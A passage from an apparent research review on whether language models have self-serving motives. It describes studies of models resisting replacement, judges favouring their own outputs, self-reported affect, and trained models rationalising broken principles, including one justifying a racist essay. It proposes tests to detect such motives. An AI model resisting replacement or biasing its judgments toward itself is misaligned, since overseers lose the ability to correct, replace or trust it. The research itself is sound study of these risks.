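| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
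| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's first figure had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, so most of the changes in that column could be noise. The drop from 76.6% to 67.9% is more reliable, and it agrees with Hao and Ho's finding that resistance weakens when the successor counts as the same self. Migliarini and colleagues see the 32.1% that remained after a direct instruction as a sign of "a robust optimization objective". But that one instruction removed more than half of the effect, which seems at least as telling, because it would be surprising if the model were trying to achieve that effect.

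Another version of the experiment made the system in use a known security risk, more likely to write malicious or vulnerable code. The rate fell in three of the six models tested and rose in the other three. This is not quite the stakes test, because it made keeping that system riskier for the company but didn't change what the model in the role stood to lose.

More reasoning generally reduced the effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. Kunda's account suggests a different outcome, because motives work through reasoning, and more reasoning gives more chances to find an excuse. The effect looks more like a quick habit that reflection corrects. However, Migliarini and colleagues warn that models sometimes recognised the dilemma as a test while reasoning and may have answered accordingly.

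In a version with real names and real test scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some that scored lower than it did. Its very low self-preservation rate may therefore come from deference rather than weighing the evidence fairly.

### Judging with a conflict of interest

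Resisting replacement is different from overrating one's own work, so none of this shows that a motive lies behind self-preference. Tests that give a judge a conflict of interest come closer to showing one. In Bloom, the software described earlier, Gupta and colleagues define self-preferential bias as "knowingly" choosing options that favour oneself when acting as a neutral judge. More reasoning reduced this bias in Claude Sonnet 4, with the largest drop between the medium and high reasoning settings.

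Longer conversations also tended to reduce the bias, because the model could take back its first answer. Forceful or manipulative questioning did not increase it. A judge with a strong goal of winning would presumably defend its first choice, so these results again suggest a habit that a model gives up fairly easily. One result points the other way. When the researchers instructed a Claude model to promote itself, Bloom could not distinguish it from the same model without the instruction, because the uninstructed model already promoted itself about as much.

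Another Claude model, Opus 4.1, did the scoring, and it might itself have been lenient. Its scores agreed well with human ones on 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86), but those transcripts covered 12 kinds of behaviour, so the agreement is little evidence of how well it scored self-preference in particular.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports a label test like the one for Mythos Preview. A protective motive should show up in this test, because every transcript showed an AI misbehaving, for example by misleading a user. Mythos 5.1 was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, but the bias was only 0.1 points out of ten. Since the test included no transcripts without misconduct, it can't show whether Claude is more lenient when there is misconduct to excuse.

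Coding agents that know which company made them have a similar conflict of interest. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 in three such roles. The models did not rate their own company's code more favourably, at least as code reviewers.

None of these tests varied what the judge or its developer stood to gain. Lehr and colleagues found self-preference in decisions about jobs and medical software, but those decisions affected the applicants and patients, not the model. Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether self-preference survives statistical correction. Roytburg and colleagues used matched answers and found that correction removes most of the apparent self-preference. What remains in some strong models could come from a motive or from something else.

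### What models report feeling

To test whether a feeling drives a bias, researchers need a way to measure the feeling. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* used the simplest measure, self-report. Models rated how winning or losing various small sums would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and separately chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts.

Eight of the nine assistant models reported stronger feelings about gains than about equal losses when they rated one outcome at a time. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. A model that acted on these feelings would favor gambles, but most of the models chose roughly by expected payoff and usually took a guaranteed amount over a gamble with the same expected payoff.

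The researchers then tried to predict two models' choices from their reported feelings, but these predictions were not reliably more accurate than ones based on the money alone. In one case, where Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier ratings, predictions from feelings were more accurate than those that assumed a single set of money preferences for all its simulated participants, but not than those that used a separate set for each participant.

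These results weaken the case for inferring a felt need from a model's reports, but they concern money rather than self-regard. Reports may also be a poor guide to what happens inside a model. Anthropic says it has observed internal states that resemble negative emotion and affect how its models behave. *Overview*, a summary of the company's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the use of probes (simple programs that read a model's internal activity) to look for such states. The probes detected more positive emotion when the model answered prompts about itself than when it dealt with distressed users. The difference in subject matter could explain this result, which doesn't show that the emotion influences how the model judges its own work.

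### Whether reward could turn an error into a goal

Even if models start without a goal of favouring themselves, training might give them one. Suppose that a model in one of the self-rewarding schemes described earlier overrates familiar wording, so that

score = quality + 0.5 · familiarity.

Suppose a judge scores each answer by adding half its familiarity to its quality. An unfamiliar answer with a quality of 7 gets 7. An answer with a quality of 6.8 and a familiarity of 1 gets 7.3, so the trainers reinforce the worse answer. After several rounds, the model writes more in the familiar style and its scores rise even if quality slips. The error has done more damage, but the judge still uses the same formula and has acquired no goal.

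Training would affect the judge differently if it also rewarded giving high ratings. If a model writes an answer, rates it and receives that rating as its reward, the easiest way to increase the reward is to rate more generously. But if the model rates only its own work during training, nothing teaches it to favour that work over other models' work, so it would probably learn to rate everything highly. To learn to favour itself, it would also have to rate other models' work and receive less reward for rating it highly. This could happen by accident if developers trained a judge on comparisons in which its own answers were usually better. The judge might then learn to pick answers in its own style even when they were worse.

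This would still be a disposition. It would become a functional goal only if the model found other ways to reach the same result when the usual one was blocked. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, show how that might begin. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B to make a particular kind of choice, such as taking risks, playing safe or complying with harmful requests. In each of ten rounds, each copy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and they trained it towards the best-scoring reply and away from the worst. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite behaviour.

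As training went on, the copies broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them to justify doing so. One decided that writing a racist essay would help society, because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. Another model rated how much the reasoning seemed to work backwards from its conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings were within a point of a human rater's in 46 of 50 cases. The trend appeared both in copies trained to take risks and in copies trained to avoid them, so it doesn't depend on one kind of choice.

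The trainers had not rewarded these excuses, because the principles were absent during training. Reward had strengthened a choice, and the model produced new arguments for it when it met a new obstacle. This is more flexible than the generous teacher's habit. But in the main version of the test, the model had to say what it thought the right response was before it went through the principles, which invites excuses. Without that request, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. A language model also tends to continue a text coherently, so it may give reasons for any conclusion it has already written, even without a goal.

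Looking inside the model could help separate these possibilities. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes probes for cases in which a hint, rather than the written reasoning, determines a model's answer. One kind of probe tries to recover the hinted answer from the model's internal activity, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. Anthropic's monitoring flagged a set of Mythos 5.1 transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model. Internal readings suggested that in some of them the model had decided on a harmful action before reasoning about it at length.

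Researchers could look in the same way for a signal in a judge that marks text as the judge's own, before and after training it on its own ratings. If the error of favouring its own text has become a goal, the judge should settle on that text before writing any reasons, and should favour it even under criteria that training never used. It should also stop favouring it when told that the rating will have no effect. A habit would probably persist then, since it doesn't depend on what the rating achieves.

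### The case against the word

Critics of motive language can argue that next-word prediction explains all these results. A model in the role of a system facing replacement writes what such a system would write in a story, and a model that has read that it will stop existing if its weights are deleted writes objections to losing them. On this view, calling the behavior a motive doesn't help predict it and suggests feelings and persistence that nobody has shown.

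In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) develop a similar explanation, but for people. They treat the human mind as something like a language model that keeps working out what a person like oneself would do in the present situation. On this theory, motivated reasoning comes from continuing a pattern that fits one's identity. A loyal party member, for instance, comes up with the arguments a loyal member would give. They accept that incentives affect people, but they think this effect can be explained without assuming an inner quantity of reward or a fixed set of preferences.

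If they are right, pattern completion does not separate models from people. This is consistent with functionalism, the philosophical view that something is a desire or a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can say that a program has a goal if it keeps working towards the same result as circumstances change, even if it does so by predicting words.

A thermostat also keeps working towards a result, so this definition of a goal may be too broad unless it also requires flexibility. A thermostat has one response to one measurement. It can't argue for a warmer room, or notice that the residents have left and the heating is pointless. If a goal does require flexibility, Hao and Ho's copies come fairly close, because their answers depended on whether the thing they identified with would survive. The models in Migliarini and colleagues' study also meet part of the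 standard, since they changed their arguments to suit their role. Unlike a father's wish for his daughter, these goals lasted only as long as the prompt or training that produced them, but a lawyer's goal also ends with the case.

The evidence of a goal is much weaker for models that score their own writing. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the judges marked down their own research proposals for feasibility, which a judge trying to make its own proposal win would have had no reason to do.

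### Tests that could find a motive in a judge

None of the studies above ran the following tests, which adapt the human experiments to a model that judges its own work.

1. Reassurance. Before scoring, the judge writes about a value it endorses or reads that it did well on an unrelated task. It then scores its own inferior answers and equally inferior ones by other models. A motive predicts that the gap between the two will shrink, whereas a general change of mood or tone should move both scores together.

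2. A different source for the feeling. Researchers could find the internal direction that represents distress and weaken it while the judge compares its own answer with a better one. If the judge became fairer to its rival but no less accurate on answers by other models, something that works like a feeling would seem to be involved.

3. Stakes for the judge. The judge reads that the developer will retire whichever model loses, or that nothing depends on the result. A third version says that two unrelated models are at stake, to check whether high stakes alone change how it judges.

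4. A choice of criteria. The judge sees two answers and decides how much accuracy, clarity and originality should count before it scores them. The researchers then swap the labels that say which answer is the judge's own. If the judge changes the weights so that "its own" answer still wins, it is behaving like the lawyer.

5. A new self. Copies trained in Hao and Ho's way to identify with their model family could judge answers by that family and by rivals, with the authors named. If they overrated the family's answers more than the original model did, while copies that identified with their running process did not, self-protection and self-preference would appear to have a common source.
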